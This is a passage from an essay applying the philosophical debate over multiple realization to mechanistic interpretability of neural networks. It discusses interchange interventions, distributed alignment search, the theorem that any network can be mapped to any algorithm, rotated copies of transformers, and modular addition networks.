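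The sum is the activation of the third unit in the second hidden layer, so it is as much a part of the network as H1 is, and not just part of our description. This weakens an objection that a defender of Fodor might raise, that the sum is itself an abstraction, chosen because we already know which differences matter.

This example favors Kim's view. The states (1,0) and (0,1) are more like two arrangements of molecules in a gas at the same temperature than like jadeite and nephrite. But Geiger and colleagues chose these weights to make the correspondence easy to see, and the states of a trained network might not share such a simple property.

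### Looking for the circuit in a trained network

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, trained a three-layer ReLU network on the same task. Each object was a random list of numbers, and the network got every answer right, including on objects that were not in its training data. Its weights did not show whether it compared each pair separately.

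Training a second program to read "first pair same" off the network's activations could show that the information is present, but information can be present without having any effect. In *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. A good enough instrument might recover the word they spell from the ripples, even though the pond doesn't use it.

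An interchange intervention tests whether the network uses a particular part of its internal state to compute its answer. The experimenter runs the network on one input, called the base, and replaces that part of its state with the corresponding part from a run on another input, called the source. Let the base be (A, A, B, C) and the source (D, E, F, F). The network answers no to both, because in each case one pair matches and the other doesn't. If the network implements the circuit, copying only the part that is supposed to carry the first pair's result should switch the base run's answer to yes, because the copied result is "differs" and the base's second pair also differs. Copying a part that merely correlates with the first pair's relation should not cause that switch.

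The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such interventions in which the network and the algorithm give the same answer. Guessing would score about 0.5 here. Geiger, Wu and colleagues searched groups of neurons in the first layer for counterparts of B1 and B2, and the best they found scored 0.60.

### Turning the axes

Their explanation was that the network does not keep its variables in separate neurons. A smaller network from the same paper, which computes "P and Q", shows how this can happen. It has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and two hidden units that hold the inputs rotated by 20 degrees. The output is true if the hidden values add up to more than 1.8.

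For the input (0,1), the hidden units are about −0.34 and 0.94, which add up to 0.60, so the answer is false. For (1,1), they are 0.60 and 1.28, which add up to 1.88, so the answer is true. Copying the first unit's value from the (1,1) run into the (0,1) run gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, and the answer stays false. If the first unit carried P, the copy would have changed the answer to true.

If we rotate the hidden values back by 20 degrees, the two coordinates are P and Q. We can then copy the first coordinate, rotate forward again and run the rest of the network. The hidden values are now 0.60 and 1.28, and the answer is true, as the algorithm predicts. Both variables were already in the network, each spread over both hidden units.

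A translation, such as a rotation, re-describes a system in new variables without losing any information. Geiger, Harding and Icard call an algorithm an abstraction-under-translation of a system if it is a constructive abstraction of some translation of that system. They propose that a system implements an algorithm only if the algorithm is an abstraction-under-translation of the system.

The condition is quite permissive. In another of their circuits, one internal variable, D1, records whether the first pair matches, while D2 computes the final answer directly from all four inputs. No variable separately records whether the second pair matches, but we can define one that is 1 when D1 and D2 agree, and it always has the value B2 would have. After this translation, the circuit is the original one. Geiger and colleagues are willing to count this as implementation in a minimal sense, but they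 doubt that it explains much. Their doubt matters because allowing any translation lets almost any network count as implementing any algorithm, as Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*.

### Distributed alignment search

Geiger, Wu and colleagues allowed only rotations, and let a training procedure find the best one. They call the method distributed alignment search. The researcher picks a layer and decides how many of the rotated coordinates to assign to each variable in the algorithm. A program then runs many interchange interventions in the rotated coordinates:

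h_new = R⁻¹((I − D)R h_base + D R h_source)

Here h_base and h_source are the layer's activations on the two inputs, R is the rotation, and I is the identity matrix, which leaves a list of numbers unchanged. D keeps the coordinates assigned to the variable under test and sets the others to zero. The formula takes those coordinates from the source and the rest from the base, then rotates the result back. After each intervention, the program compares the network's answer with the algorithm's and adjusts R, but not the network's weights, to reduce the mismatch.

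In the first layer of a network with 16 units per layer, the best rotation reached an accuracy of 1.00 using eight coordinates for each of the two variables, which is the whole layer. With two coordinates each, accuracy was 0.97, and with one each it was 0.88. The best score was 0.57 in the second layer and 0.50 in the third, as expected if the network had already combined the two comparisons by then. Each score is the best of three searches and was measured on the same interventions used to fit the rotation, so it may be slightly too high.

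A search this flexible might find an algorithm that the network doesn't implement. To check, Geiger, Wu and colleagues ran it on untrained networks with random weights, which performed the task at chance. In small networks the search found nothing. The search's accuracy rose only when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude wider than the 16-number input, which gave it far more random structure to exploit. The perfect score in a 16-unit layer is therefore good evidence that the structure it found came from training.

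They also tested whether the coordinates for "first pair same" only stored the objects, leaving the comparison for later. A second rotation within those coordinates failed to isolate the identity of the first object, with an accuracy of 0.51. The result was different for BERT, a language model they had trained further to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The search found a variable for whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal", again with an accuracy of 1.00. But this variable could be split into one part for each word, with accuracies of up to 0.98. So a perfect match alone doesn't show whether a network has computed a relation or only stored what it would need to compute it.

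The trained network is a harder case for Fodor and Kim than the hand-built one. No neuron or group of neurons stands for "first pair same", which fits Fodor's view. But the rotation functions as one of Kim's restricted bridge laws. It specifies which combinations of activations must take which values for the pair to count as "same" in this network. The drop from 1.00 to 0.88 suggests that one such combination accounts for most but not all of the effect, so the common property is more complex than a single sum. The law is also very local, since a network trained from another seed would generally need its own rotation.

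### Interventions outside the normal range

An experimenter could accidentally put the hand-built network in the state (1,1) by copying H1 alone from a run on 1, 0 into a run on 0, 1. Copying H1 and H2 together avoids this, because some actual input always produces the resulting combination. With a learned rotation, the resulting combination may be one that no actual input produces.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that three common intervention methods, including a variant of distributed alignment search, all pushed networks into states unlike those that arise naturally. Some of these departures are harmless because the next layer's weights cancel them out, just as they cancel the difference between (1,0) and (0,1). Others can activate pathways that the network does not normally use, so an intervention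 may produce the predicted answer through a mechanism that plays no part in ordinary runs. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) explains that this is hard to detect in a real network because nobody knows in advance which interventions succeed for the right reason.

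## The theorem that any network can be mapped to any algorithm

Distributed alignment search looks for an algorithm in a network by rotating the network's activations. More algorithms can be found with maps more flexible than rotations, and if any map is allowed, nearly every network implements every algorithm that has the same outputs.

That would make multiple realization an empty claim. Some networks that check whether a list contains every number exactly once do so by sorting, and others by counting. If each network implements all six procedures, then any two of them run the same algorithm, including pairs that Sun and Toneva built to run different ones. Knowing that a network runs the algorithm would then support no prediction beyond its answers, so Fodor would have no kind to defend. Kim's procedure would also fail, because almost anything in a network could fill almost any role.

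### Rocks and walls

In an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), Putnam argued that every ordinary physical system implements every finite automaton, which is a machine defined by a list of states and rules for moving between them. His argument relies on relabelling physical states. Suppose an automaton alternates between states A and B, while a rock passes through four physical states, r1 to r4. If we define A as "r1 or r3" and B as "r2 or r4", the rock has run the automaton. John Searle argued similarly in 1992 that a wall runs a word processor. In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996), Chalmers replied that Putnam's argument fails because a system implements an automaton only if it would also have behaved correctly in other circumstances. His *On implementing a computation* (1994) requires the system's causal structure to mirror the computation's formal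 structure, with a separate part of the system for each component of a computational state.

*Counterfactuals cannot count* (Bishop 2002) later defended the weaker claim that, over a finite period, every open system goes through the steps of any given run of an automaton. Shagrir argued that even theories like Chalmers's allow one system to implement several complex automata at once.

Sutter and colleagues proved that any network can be mapped to any algorithm under causal abstraction. This holds even though causal abstraction seems to meet Chalmers's demands, since it gives each variable its own part of the (translated) network and tests what happens under interventions.

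### The theorem and its conditions

The formula for distributed alignment search used a rotation R. Replace R with any reversible function φ, however complicated. The theorem states that for any algorithm, and any network that meets five conditions, some choice of φ in each layer makes every interchange intervention agree with the algorithm. The conditions are:

- The possible inputs can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, even if the list never ends. Texts and digital images qualify.
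- Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
- In every layer, there are activations that lead to each possible output.
- The network is deep and wide enough to give each variable in the algorithm its own neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron left over in each layer.
- The network already solves the task.

The last condition means that "any algorithm" covers only algorithms that give the same answers as the network. Sutter and colleagues prove that the second condition holds with probability 1 for transformers with random starting weights, if we ignore rounding. But the thirteen-variable network fails it, because a first pair of 0, 0 and a first pair of 1, 1 both put (H1, H2) in the state (0,0), which doesn't show whether the first input was 0 or 1. Losing this information reduces the range of algorithms the network can be mapped to. For example,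 no φ could map its hidden layers to an algorithm that stores the value of the first input.

We can illustrate the idea of the proof with a layer of two neurons and an algorithm with one internal variable. We first number the inputs. Each input produces different activations, so φ can re-describe the activations for input 7 as (7, 7) and those for input 12 as (12, 12). Either coordinate identifies the input and therefore determines the value of the variable, so we let the first coordinate represent the variable. An interchange intervention with base 7 and source 12 then replaces the first coordinate of (7, 7) with that of (12, 12), which gives (12, 7).

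No input produces (12, 7), so we can still choose which activations it stands for. We compute the algorithm's output on input 7 with its variable set to the value from input 12, then choose activations that make the network produce the same output. Unused activations are always available, because uncountably many lead to each output and there are only countably many combinations to cover. Repeating this for every pair of inputs, and layer by layer if the algorithm has more variables, gives a map under which the network's output always matches the algorithm's.

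The network turns the chosen activations into an output, but the map is in effect an answer key, because whoever builds it has already worked out which output the algorithm requires. Sutter and colleagues call this extreme overfitting.

### Can a program learn such maps?

A proof that a map exists does not show that anyone could find it, so Sutter and colleagues trained maps on the two-pairs task, using a network with three layers of 16 units. They compared rotations with reversible neural networks, which are non-linear functions that can be run backwards, and scored both on interventions not used in training.

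With rotations as the maps, accuracy for the algorithm that compares both pairs fell sharply in the third layer, much as in the original experiments. With reversible networks, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer and so no longer gave evidence of where the network makes the comparison. The most complex maps reached over 80% accuracy, far above chance, even when the network under study was untrained.

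Geiger and colleagues write that multi-layered reversible networks could not learn the maps whose existence the theorem guarantees. The experiments support this for only one of the three algorithms tested on this task. That algorithm copies the first object into a variable and does everything else in a single step, and its accuracy stayed near 50%. The reversible networks were probably too small, since they could fit 1,000 training examples with over 99% accuracy but reached at most 55% on 1.28 million.

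Sutter and colleagues also trained two networks, each to follow a different algorithm for the same task. The input was three pairs of objects, and the correct answer was yes if the middle pair matched and at least one outer pair did too. One algorithm checks whether the left and middle pairs both match, does the same for the middle and right pairs, and answers yes if either check succeeds. The other checks whether either outer pair matches and answers yes if the middle pair matches too. In the second layer, rotations perfectly matched each network to the algorithm it was trained to follow, but matched the other algorithm only about 75% of the time in one network and 65% in the other. Maps that were themselves reversible neural networks matched both algorithms almost perfectly in both trained networks. This is the most damaging result for unrestricted maps, because the correct algorithm was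 known and the maps could not distinguish it from the other.

The language-model experiments used Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million weights. In a typical text, Juana and Kristi find a mango, and the model must complete "Kristi gave it to" with "Juana". The algorithm's one internal variable records whether the giver is the person named first or second. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million weights learned the task, yet reversible networks reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on untrained models of every size. The largest model began to succeed at the task around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map was nearly perfect throughout training and even before it. Rotations were nearly perfect only after training had finished.

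The untrained models cannot do the task, so they do not meet the theorem's last condition. If an intervention makes such a model produce the right name, that result must come from the map.

### One network, many algorithms

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied the reverse of multiple realization, in which one network has many descriptions. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough to check every possible circuit in it, and 85 circuits computed XOR perfectly on their own. They then examined which logic gate each unit in a circuit could stand for and found 45,543 consistent readings, an average of about 536 per circuit.

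They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and placing them in the network. One checks that at least one input is true and that not both are, while the other checks for "A but not B" and for "B but not A". Both algorithms matched the network perfectly under interchange interventions, in a total of 159 different placements.

As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started from algorithms. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced these numbers, though adding gates beyond four made no significant difference. The reduction is roughly what Block's view of demanding tasks would suggest, although he wrote about variety among realizers, not descriptions.

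Some of the surplus explanations come from redundancy. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example. Two units, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is "A or B". Either unit alone reproduces the network's behaviour, so there are two smallest circuits and no reason to prefer one. If the input is 1 and we set A to 0, the full network still outputs 1 because B is intact, but the circuit containing only A outputs 0. Setting B to 0 rules out the other small circuit in the same way, which leaves the circuit with both units. More interventions can therefore remove some of the surplus explanations, whereas a preference for small circuits would have favoured the wrong ones.

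The danger for Fodor and Kim is that researchers may miscount realizers. Two teams could study identical copies of one network, report different circuits, and conclude that the algorithm has two realizers. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports a similar case in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion weights. When the researchers varied the inputs, a circuit-finding program returned circuits that had different parts but were functionally interchangeable. It is unclear how common this is. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) found that its alternative circuits were not interchangeable, and *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) found that alternatives were common when a language model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high.

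### Restricting the maps

One remedy is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations. The theorem then no longer applies, because a linear map cannot store the answer for each input. In the experiment with three pairs, limiting the maps to rotations identified the right algorithm.

Allowing only linear maps assumes that networks store information linearly. Geiger and colleagues describe small recurrent networks, trained to repeat sequences of symbols, that store a symbol's identity in the direction of a vector and its position in the vector's size, and no rotation can separate the two. They add that nobody had yet found a non-linear variable of this kind in a pretrained large language model, so the assumption may rule out little there. But making it settles part of the dispute in advance. A network that ran a familiar algorithm in a non-linear code would be the kind of unusual realizer that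 Fodor's argument depends on, yet it would not count as a realizer if only linear maps were allowed.

Linear maps do not guarantee a unique answer either. Méloux and colleagues found their 159 placements using the network's own neurons, without even a rotation. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features* that a linear map can make a variable appear where the network has none. They imagine adding a neuron to a language model that is −1 when the subject of a sentence is masculine and +1 when it is feminine. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so it affects nothing. Another direction in the same layer controls whether the next verb is singular or plural.

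A map can exploit this. Suppose the verb direction has the value −0.5 for singular subjects, and any positive value produces a plural verb. "The man next to the counter" is at (−1, −0.5), and the same phrase with "woman" is at (1, −0.5). If the map treats the diagonal between the two directions as one coordinate, copying that coordinate from the woman's sentence into the man's moves the man's sentence to (0, 0.5), and the verb changes from "is" to "are". Gender now seems to control the number of the verb, although it has no such effect in normal runs. Using linear maps slightly more flexible than rotations, the researchers found features like this in real models, for both grammatical agreement and two-digit addition.

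Another remedy is to set stricter conditions on the vehicle, whatever in the network carries a variable's content. Geiger and colleagues give three conditions for a vehicle to represent something: it carries the information, the system uses that information for the task, and the vehicle can sometimes be wrong. The gender neuron fails the second condition. Geiger and colleagues also suggest that vehicles should be "native to how the system works", which the proof's answer key is not. Matching under interventions cannot by itself establish that a vehicle is native. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) explains that an exact transformation does not determine where in the network each variable is.

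There is no agreed test for what is native. Appealing to natural properties would also go beyond the view that explanation is about control and what would happen under interventions. It would favour Kim in one respect, because an algorithm's states within a single network would no longer count as realizing one variable if they had nothing natural in common. Fodor could still say that an algorithm has dissimilar vehicles in different networks.

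### Implementation without explanation

Geiger and colleagues prefer to keep a minimal notion of implementation and accept the theorem's consequences. An experimenter can use even a strange translation to work out how to change the network's behaviour in the ways the algorithm predicts, and they think that is enough for implementation. But they deny that every true claim of implementation explains much. A good explanation should also help predict what the system will do on new inputs.

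In their example, a child succeeds at the two-pairs task with shapes and faces. If the child compares each pair and then compares the results, the same method should work when one pair consists of arrows pointing up or down. If the child fails with arrows, the original explanation overstated what the child could do. They cite similar evidence from language models, where variables that researchers had located with linear maps helped predict whether a model would succeed on altered versions of a task, such as a price comparison in Canadian dollars or Turkish lira.

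The mango experiment supports this reply, because testing the maps on new names distinguished a model that had learned the task from one that had not. When Sutter and colleagues used names that had not appeared in the maps' training, they could no longer find an alignment for the untrained model. For the fully trained model with 410 million weights, reversible networks still scored perfectly and rotations scored reasonably well.

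But the value of a test on new inputs depends on which inputs are chosen. In the three-pairs experiment, the maps that matched the wrong algorithm also matched it on new interventions, because those came from the same distribution as the training examples. Researchers have to decide which inputs are different enough to be a fair test, and that depends on what the explanation is for.

The reply also implies that a claim of multiple realization has to mean that the same algorithm predicts how both networks will behave on untested inputs. If any network can be mapped to any algorithm, showing only that two networks implement the same one is uninformative. This requirement is close to the standard that Fodor and Kim already applied to kinds. It also makes sharing an algorithm a matter of degree, because an algorithm may predict two networks' behaviour well on some new inputs and badly on others.

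## Reordered and rotated copies of a network

Two networks can have different weights and still compute the same function on every possible input. Anyone can make such a pair from a single trained network. If every such copy counted as a new realizer, multiple realization would be everywhere and mean very little.

### Copies that compute the same function

Consider a network with two inputs, two ReLU units and one output:

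- h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
- h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
- y = 2h1 + 3h2

For the input (3, 1), h1 is 2, h2 is 4 and y is 16. Swapping the two units, along with their outgoing weights, makes h1 equal to 4 and h2 equal to 2, and the output is 3 × 4 + 2 × 2, which is still 16. Four of the six weights have changed, but the calculation is the same. A layer of n units can be ordered in n! ways (n × (n − 1) × … × 1). That is 24 for four units, and a number with 507 digits for 256 units.

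We can make more copies by rescaling the weights. If we multiply the incoming weights of h1 by 10 and divide its outgoing weight by 10, h1 becomes 20 and contributes 0.2 × 20 = 4 to the output, as before. This works because ReLU(cz) = c × ReLU(z) for any positive number c, so even this tiny network has infinitely many rescaled copies.

Rotating a layer of ReLU units usually changes the function the network computes. Suppose the sums entering two units are 1 and −1. ReLU turns these into (1, 0). If we first rotate the sums by 45 degrees, they become (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0).

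We can rotate a transformer's running list of numbers without changing the network's output, because components read from the list by multiplying by weights and write to it by adding. If every component writes in rotated coordinates, we can undo the rotation wherever a component reads: (hR)(R⁻¹W) = hW, where h is the list, R the rotation and W the reading weights. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, includes this rotation among the symmetries of a small transformer, along with reordering its attention heads and reordering or rescaling its ReLU units. The rotation preserves the output exactly only if we first absorb any scale factors on individual coordinates into the neighbouring weights.

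### Corkscrews and a four-part test

Lawrence Shapiro asked a similar question about corkscrews in *Multiple Realizations* (2000). Two corkscrews that differ only in color are not different realizations of a corkscrew, because color doesn't help remove corks. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Shapiro said the same of a steel corkscrew and an aluminum one, because the two metals are alike in the properties that matter for the job. A waiter's corkscrew and a winged one are better candidates, since they pull the cork by different mechanisms.

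Polger and Shapiro, in *The Multiple Realization Book* (2016), developed this idea into a test. Things of types A and B are multiple realizers of a kind if they meet four conditions:

1. One science or model classifies As and Bs as the same kind.
2. Another classifies them as different kinds.
3. The features that lead the second to separate them are among those that lead the first to group them together.
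4. The difference between As and Bs is distinct from the ordinary variation within the first science's kind.

Corkscrews with differently colored handles fail the third condition. Corkscrews with slightly different handle lengths meet the third condition, because length affects leverage, but fail the fourth. Digital and analogue watches meet all four. Polger and Shapiro explain on the Blog of the APA that an hourglass and a watch fail the first condition because the two are not similar enough.

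For networks, the first classification can be by algorithm and the second by mechanism. Reordered copies then fail the second condition, because a unit's position in the list is only a label. If we instead classified networks by the order of their units, the copies would fail the third condition, because the order contributes nothing to the answer.

Rescaled copies are less clear-cut. The size of a weight affects the calculation, and the copies work only because one change makes up for another. The philosopher Kenneth Aizawa calls these "compensatory differences". For example, a wire that is twice as long and has twice the cross-section has the same electrical resistance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Aizawa counts such differences as multiple realization. He is right that relevant properties can differ without changing the result. But nobody who studies mechanisms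 in networks would put a unit with weights of 10 and 0.2 in a different kind from one with weights of 1 and 2, because the mechanism is the same and the weights have the same product.

The test depends heavily on how scientists classify things, and Mark Couch objected that scientists in the same field often disagree about these classifications. Polger and Shapiro replied that a science's classifications are fallible but still the best evidence of what the science's kinds are. This reply is less convincing for neural networks, whose mechanisms have no settled classification.

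William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale had already identified a related problem. Philosophers often describe minds coarsely and brains finely, which makes almost any kind look multiply realized. The claim "Both networks sort the list, but their weights differ" has the same fault. A fair comparison would describe the mechanisms about as coarsely as the algorithm.

Mazviita Chirimuuta thought the test was too strict. Living systems often maintain a function when their lower-level mechanisms change, and she argued that the fourth condition would probably exclude many such cases, even though biologists find them important.

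### Too similar or too different

Shapiro argued that even when two networks differ in ways that matter, multiple realization faces a dilemma. If the realizers share the properties that enable them to perform the function, they are not really different realizers. If they don't, they belong to different kinds, and there is little reason to group them under one higher-level kind. The only laws covering both would be what he called "numbingly dull", such as the law that all mousetraps can catch mice.

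Sun and Toneva's list-checking networks illustrate the dilemma. Two reordered copies of a sorting network are too similar to be different realizers. A sorting network and a counting network differ enough, but they run different algorithms. We can still group them as "networks that check lists correctly", and under that description they could pass the four-part test. But then most of what we know about both is that they check lists correctly, which is how we defined the group.

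Shapiro's dilemma is less convincing when the networks' mechanisms partly overlap. Suppose two networks both sort the list but check it differently. If sorting fails on some unusual input, both are likely to go wrong, and that regularity is not part of the definition of checking a list. Shapiro's argument works only if the networks share either so many properties that their mechanisms are the same or so few that nothing interesting follows, and there is no general reason why they should.

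Weiskopf (2020), in *The functional unity of special science kinds*, gives a biological example of this sort. Horseshoe crabs and mammals both see Mach bands, which are illusory light or dark stripes at the ends of a gradual change in brightness. The standard explanation is lateral inhibition, in which strongly stimulated cells dampen the signals of their neighbours. In the crab, this happens through a nearly random tangle of nerve fibres that use histamine as a chemical messenger. Mammals have neatly layered retinas, with specialized horizontal cells and a different messenger, GABA. The illusion is not part of what makes something an eye, so it is the kind of shared regularity that Shapiro's dilemma rules out.

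Weiskopf admits that the standard explanation of Mach bands may be wrong, because simple inhibition models don't explain why the bands seem absent at sharp edges. Even then, lateral inhibition would still occur in both animals, and engineers have built it into silicon chips. A drug that blocks chemical messengers would stop it in a retina but not in a chip.

Shapiro drew the opposite conclusion from lateral inhibition, taking its recurrence as a sign that there are few ways to build a visual system. Both views seem partly right. The animals share a mechanism if we describe it as inhibition between neighbours, but not if we describe the cells and chemicals. Weiskopf's case shows that an informative generalization can hold across animals with different cells and chemicals, but not that it would still hold if the animals had no mechanism in common at any level.

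### Selection by results

Rosenberg (2001), in *On Multiple Realization and the Special Sciences*, replied that Shapiro had overlooked where multiple realization comes from. Natural selection favours structures for their effects, so it cannot distinguish between two structures with the same effects. Given enough time, it will produce different structures that perform the same function. Competition speeds this up, because each new trait creates a new problem for rivals.

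Rosenberg's example is the gene. Biologists had to revise "All genes are made of DNA" to "DNA or RNA" once they discovered retroviruses. They later discovered prions, proteins that pass on their shape without any nucleic acid. If Rosenberg is right to count prions as carriers of heredity, the realizers don't even share the chemistry of nucleic acids. He concluded that any law linking a function to one kind of structure will be temporary.

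Rosenberg also criticized Shapiro's proposed solution to the dilemma. Shapiro had suggested that a kind such as "eye" is useful even without interesting laws, because comparing a camera eye with a compound eye helps biologists see which features matter for vision. Rosenberg answered that this makes functional kinds a list of things to be explained, whereas defenders of the special sciences wanted to use those kinds in explanations.

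Training resembles natural selection in that the measured error depends only on a network's outputs. But many training programs also penalize large weights, usually through the sum of their squares, and this penalty differs between some copies. In the two-unit example, the squared weights of the first unit add up to 1 + 1 + 4 = 6. After rescaling, they add up to 100 + 100 + 0.04 = 200.04, so training with this penalty would favour the original. Retrained copies also start with the same architecture and usually have no rivals to adapt to. Rosenberg's argument is therefore a reason to expect some variety among networks, but a weaker one than it is for organisms.

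Rosenberg expected thought to have far more varied realizers than vision or digestion because thought is more complex, whereas Block expected complexity to reduce variety. Sets of networks trained on easy and hard tasks could provide evidence on this. These include the modular addition networks whose mechanisms researchers have worked out in detail.

### Rotations between retrained transformers

McCann's study tested whether networks from different seeds are the same apart from a rotation. The smaller models were two-layer transformers with 104,448 weights each. At each position in a string of three types of bracket, they were trained to identify the bracket, give its nesting depth, and indicate whether the string had broken any rules so far. McCann trained five of them with the same fixed input and output weights, and another five that shared only the architecture and the task. The larger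 models were nine Pythia models with about 70 million weights each, trained from different seeds.

McCann used sparse autoencoders to compare features. A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained to represent activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary. Its encoder computes how strongly each feature is present. Its decoder stores a direction for each feature and reconstructs the activations by adding these directions, weighted by those strengths.

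Researchers often compare two dictionaries by finding, for each decoder direction in one, the closest direction in the other. The cosine similarity of the two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. By this measure the networks looked almost identical. In the middle layers of the Pythia models, at least 99% of features had a match above 0.5, and the average best match was 0.91 to 0.93. In the small transformers, 98% of features had a match above 0.5, and the average best match was 0.89.

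But an autoencoder trained on one network did not work on another. McCann measured how much of the variation in the second network's activations the autoencoder could reconstruct. A score of 1 is perfect, and a score below 0 is worse than always guessing the average. McCann then found the single rotation that best lined up the two networks' activations on one batch of inputs, applied it, and repeated the measurement. The table gives the ranges across layers. The results for the small transformers are from the group with shared input and output weights.

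| Measure | Small transformers, before rotation | After | Pythia, before rotation | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variation reconstructed | below 0 | 0.97 to 0.99 | −2.11 to 0.75 | 0.85 to 0.99 |
| Correlation of each feature's activity across seeds | 0.03 to 0.51 | 0.27 to 0.74 | 0.01 to 0.08 | 0.25 to 0.44 |

A high score can result merely from a rotation that lines up the directions in which activations vary most. In the small transformers, random noise with the same average and overall pattern of spread as the real activations scored 0.94 to 0.98, so the first row is not strong evidence that the networks differ by little more than a rotation.

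The second row is more informative because it measures whether the same feature is active on the same inputs. Rotation increases the correlations a lot, but they remain well below 1. In the Pythia models, rotation raised the share of features with a correlation above 0.5 from at most 8% to between 15% and 51%, depending on the layer.

McCann also found that the rotations look random. The squared distance between a rotation R and no rotation is 2d − 2 × trace(R), where d is the number of coordinates and the trace is the sum of the numbers on R's diagonal. For a random rotation the trace is close to 0, so with 512 coordinates the distance should be about √1024 = 32. The average distance in the Pythia models was 31.99, and a more detailed statistical test also found no difference from random rotations. This shows that the networks' coordinates are unrelated, but not that the networks are otherwise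 the same, since the best rotation between two quite different networks could look random too.

A random rotation also makes the decoder results puzzling. With 512 coordinates and about 4,000 features, the best match for a randomly rotated direction should have a cosine below 0.2, not above 0.9. Perhaps the autoencoders started from the same random directions and stayed close to them during training. The match would then come from the autoencoders and not from the language models.

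The weights provide the clearest evidence that these networks are not exact rotated copies. McCann searched for the reordering, rescaling and rotation that would bring the small transformers' weights as close together as possible. The worst-matching set of weights still had a mean squared difference of 0.26 to 0.30, far above McCann's limit of 0.001 for a match. McCann also replaced each of ten components with its average output and measured how much the error rose. The effects in one network correlated with those in another at only 0.52 to 0.69. So the networks behave in nearly the same way, and their activations partly match after rotation, but their corresponding components do not all have the same function.

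These figures need further tests before they can be extended to much larger models. McCann names models with over 10 billion weights as the next step, and the largest models in the study had less than a hundredth as many.

### Whether a rotation is a real difference

An exact rotated copy of a network is not a second realizer of the algorithm. The rotation changes every number in the running list, but both networks still read the same information from it, just as turning a map changes every coordinate without changing the roads.

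This holds only if nothing else depends on the axes, but some training methods and rounding do. Adam, for example, sets each weight's step from that weight's past gradients, so further training would change rotated copies differently. Computers also round each number separately. A machine that keeps one decimal place stores (1, 0) exactly, but after a 45-degree rotation it stores (0.7, 0.7), which rotates back to about (0.99, 0). Rounding that coarse could cause errors in one copy and not in the other.

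Rotated copies can therefore respond differently to further training or compression. These are real physical differences, and an engineer choosing a network for a small device might reasonably classify the copies as different kinds. But the differences are not part of how the network gets its answer, so for the algorithm they fail Polger and Shapiro's third condition, much as differences in color do for corkscrews.

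McCann trained the small transformers with a variant of Adam and 16-bit arithmetic, both of which treat the axes as special. If such choices had strongly tied features to single axes in the Pythia models too, the rotations between seeds should have looked like reorderings, perhaps with some signs flipped. They were only about 7% closer to the nearest plain reordering than to no rotation, the same result that searching for the best reordering would give for a random rotation. But one or two special axes among 512 would barely affect that figure.

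For exact copies, Kim's local reductions apply more widely than they first appear to. Once researchers know how the running list in one network carries a variable, a single formula containing R gives the answer for every rotated copy, and they only have to measure R. Such copies don't support Fodor's argument, because they share a mechanism. The retrained networks in McCann's study support it better, because much of the difference between them remains after the best rotation. But some of the remaining difference may come from the autoencoders, and some from parts that hardly affect the output. McCann found two attention heads in one small transformer that had large weights but almost no effect on its performance.

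## Networks trained on modular addition and permutation groups

McCann's study left it unclear how much of the difference between retrained transformers affects how they get their answers. We can judge this more firmly in small networks that do arithmetic, because researchers have found formulas for what their neurons compute. For about two years, networks trained on modular addition looked like a clear case of one task with two kinds of realizer, but later work cast doubt on this.

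Modular addition uses the numbers from 0 to n − 1, and counting starts again from 0 when a sum reaches n. Modulo 12, for example, 9 + 10 is 7, because 19 is 7 more than 12. A network trained on this task takes two numbers, a and b, and computes a score called a logit for each possible answer c. Its answer is the c with the highest logit.

### Addition by rotation

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. They used 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs for training and tested the network on the rest. It soon got every training pair right but failed on new pairs until about 10,000 passes through the data, when its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed success "grokking".

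The network turned out to be using trigonometry. Choose a whole number k, called the frequency, and let w = 2πk/n. The network then works as follows:

1. It places a at the point (cos wa, sin wa) on a circle, and b at (cos wb, sin wb).
2. It combines the two points into one at angle w(a + b), using the identities cos w(a + b) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb and sin w(a + b) = sin wa cos wb + cos wa sin wb.
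3. For each possible answer c, it computes cos w(a + b − c), which is 1 when c is correct.
4. It adds up these values over several frequencies.

The last step is necessary because a single frequency separates some answers poorly. At frequency 1, an answer that is off by one scores cos(2π/113), or about 0.998. At frequency 41, the same wrong answer is 131 degrees away from the right one and scores −0.65, but other wrong answers score nearly 1. Only the correct answer scores 1 at every frequency. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

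Cosine waves at these five frequencies explained 95% of the variation in the logits. For each of 433 of the 512 neurons in the network's MLP, a formula in a single frequency explained more than 85% of the variation. When the researchers replaced these neurons' activations with the formula's values, the network's error rose by only 3%. Removing the five frequencies from the logits reduced performance to chance, while removing everything else cut the error by 70%.

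### The clock and the pizza

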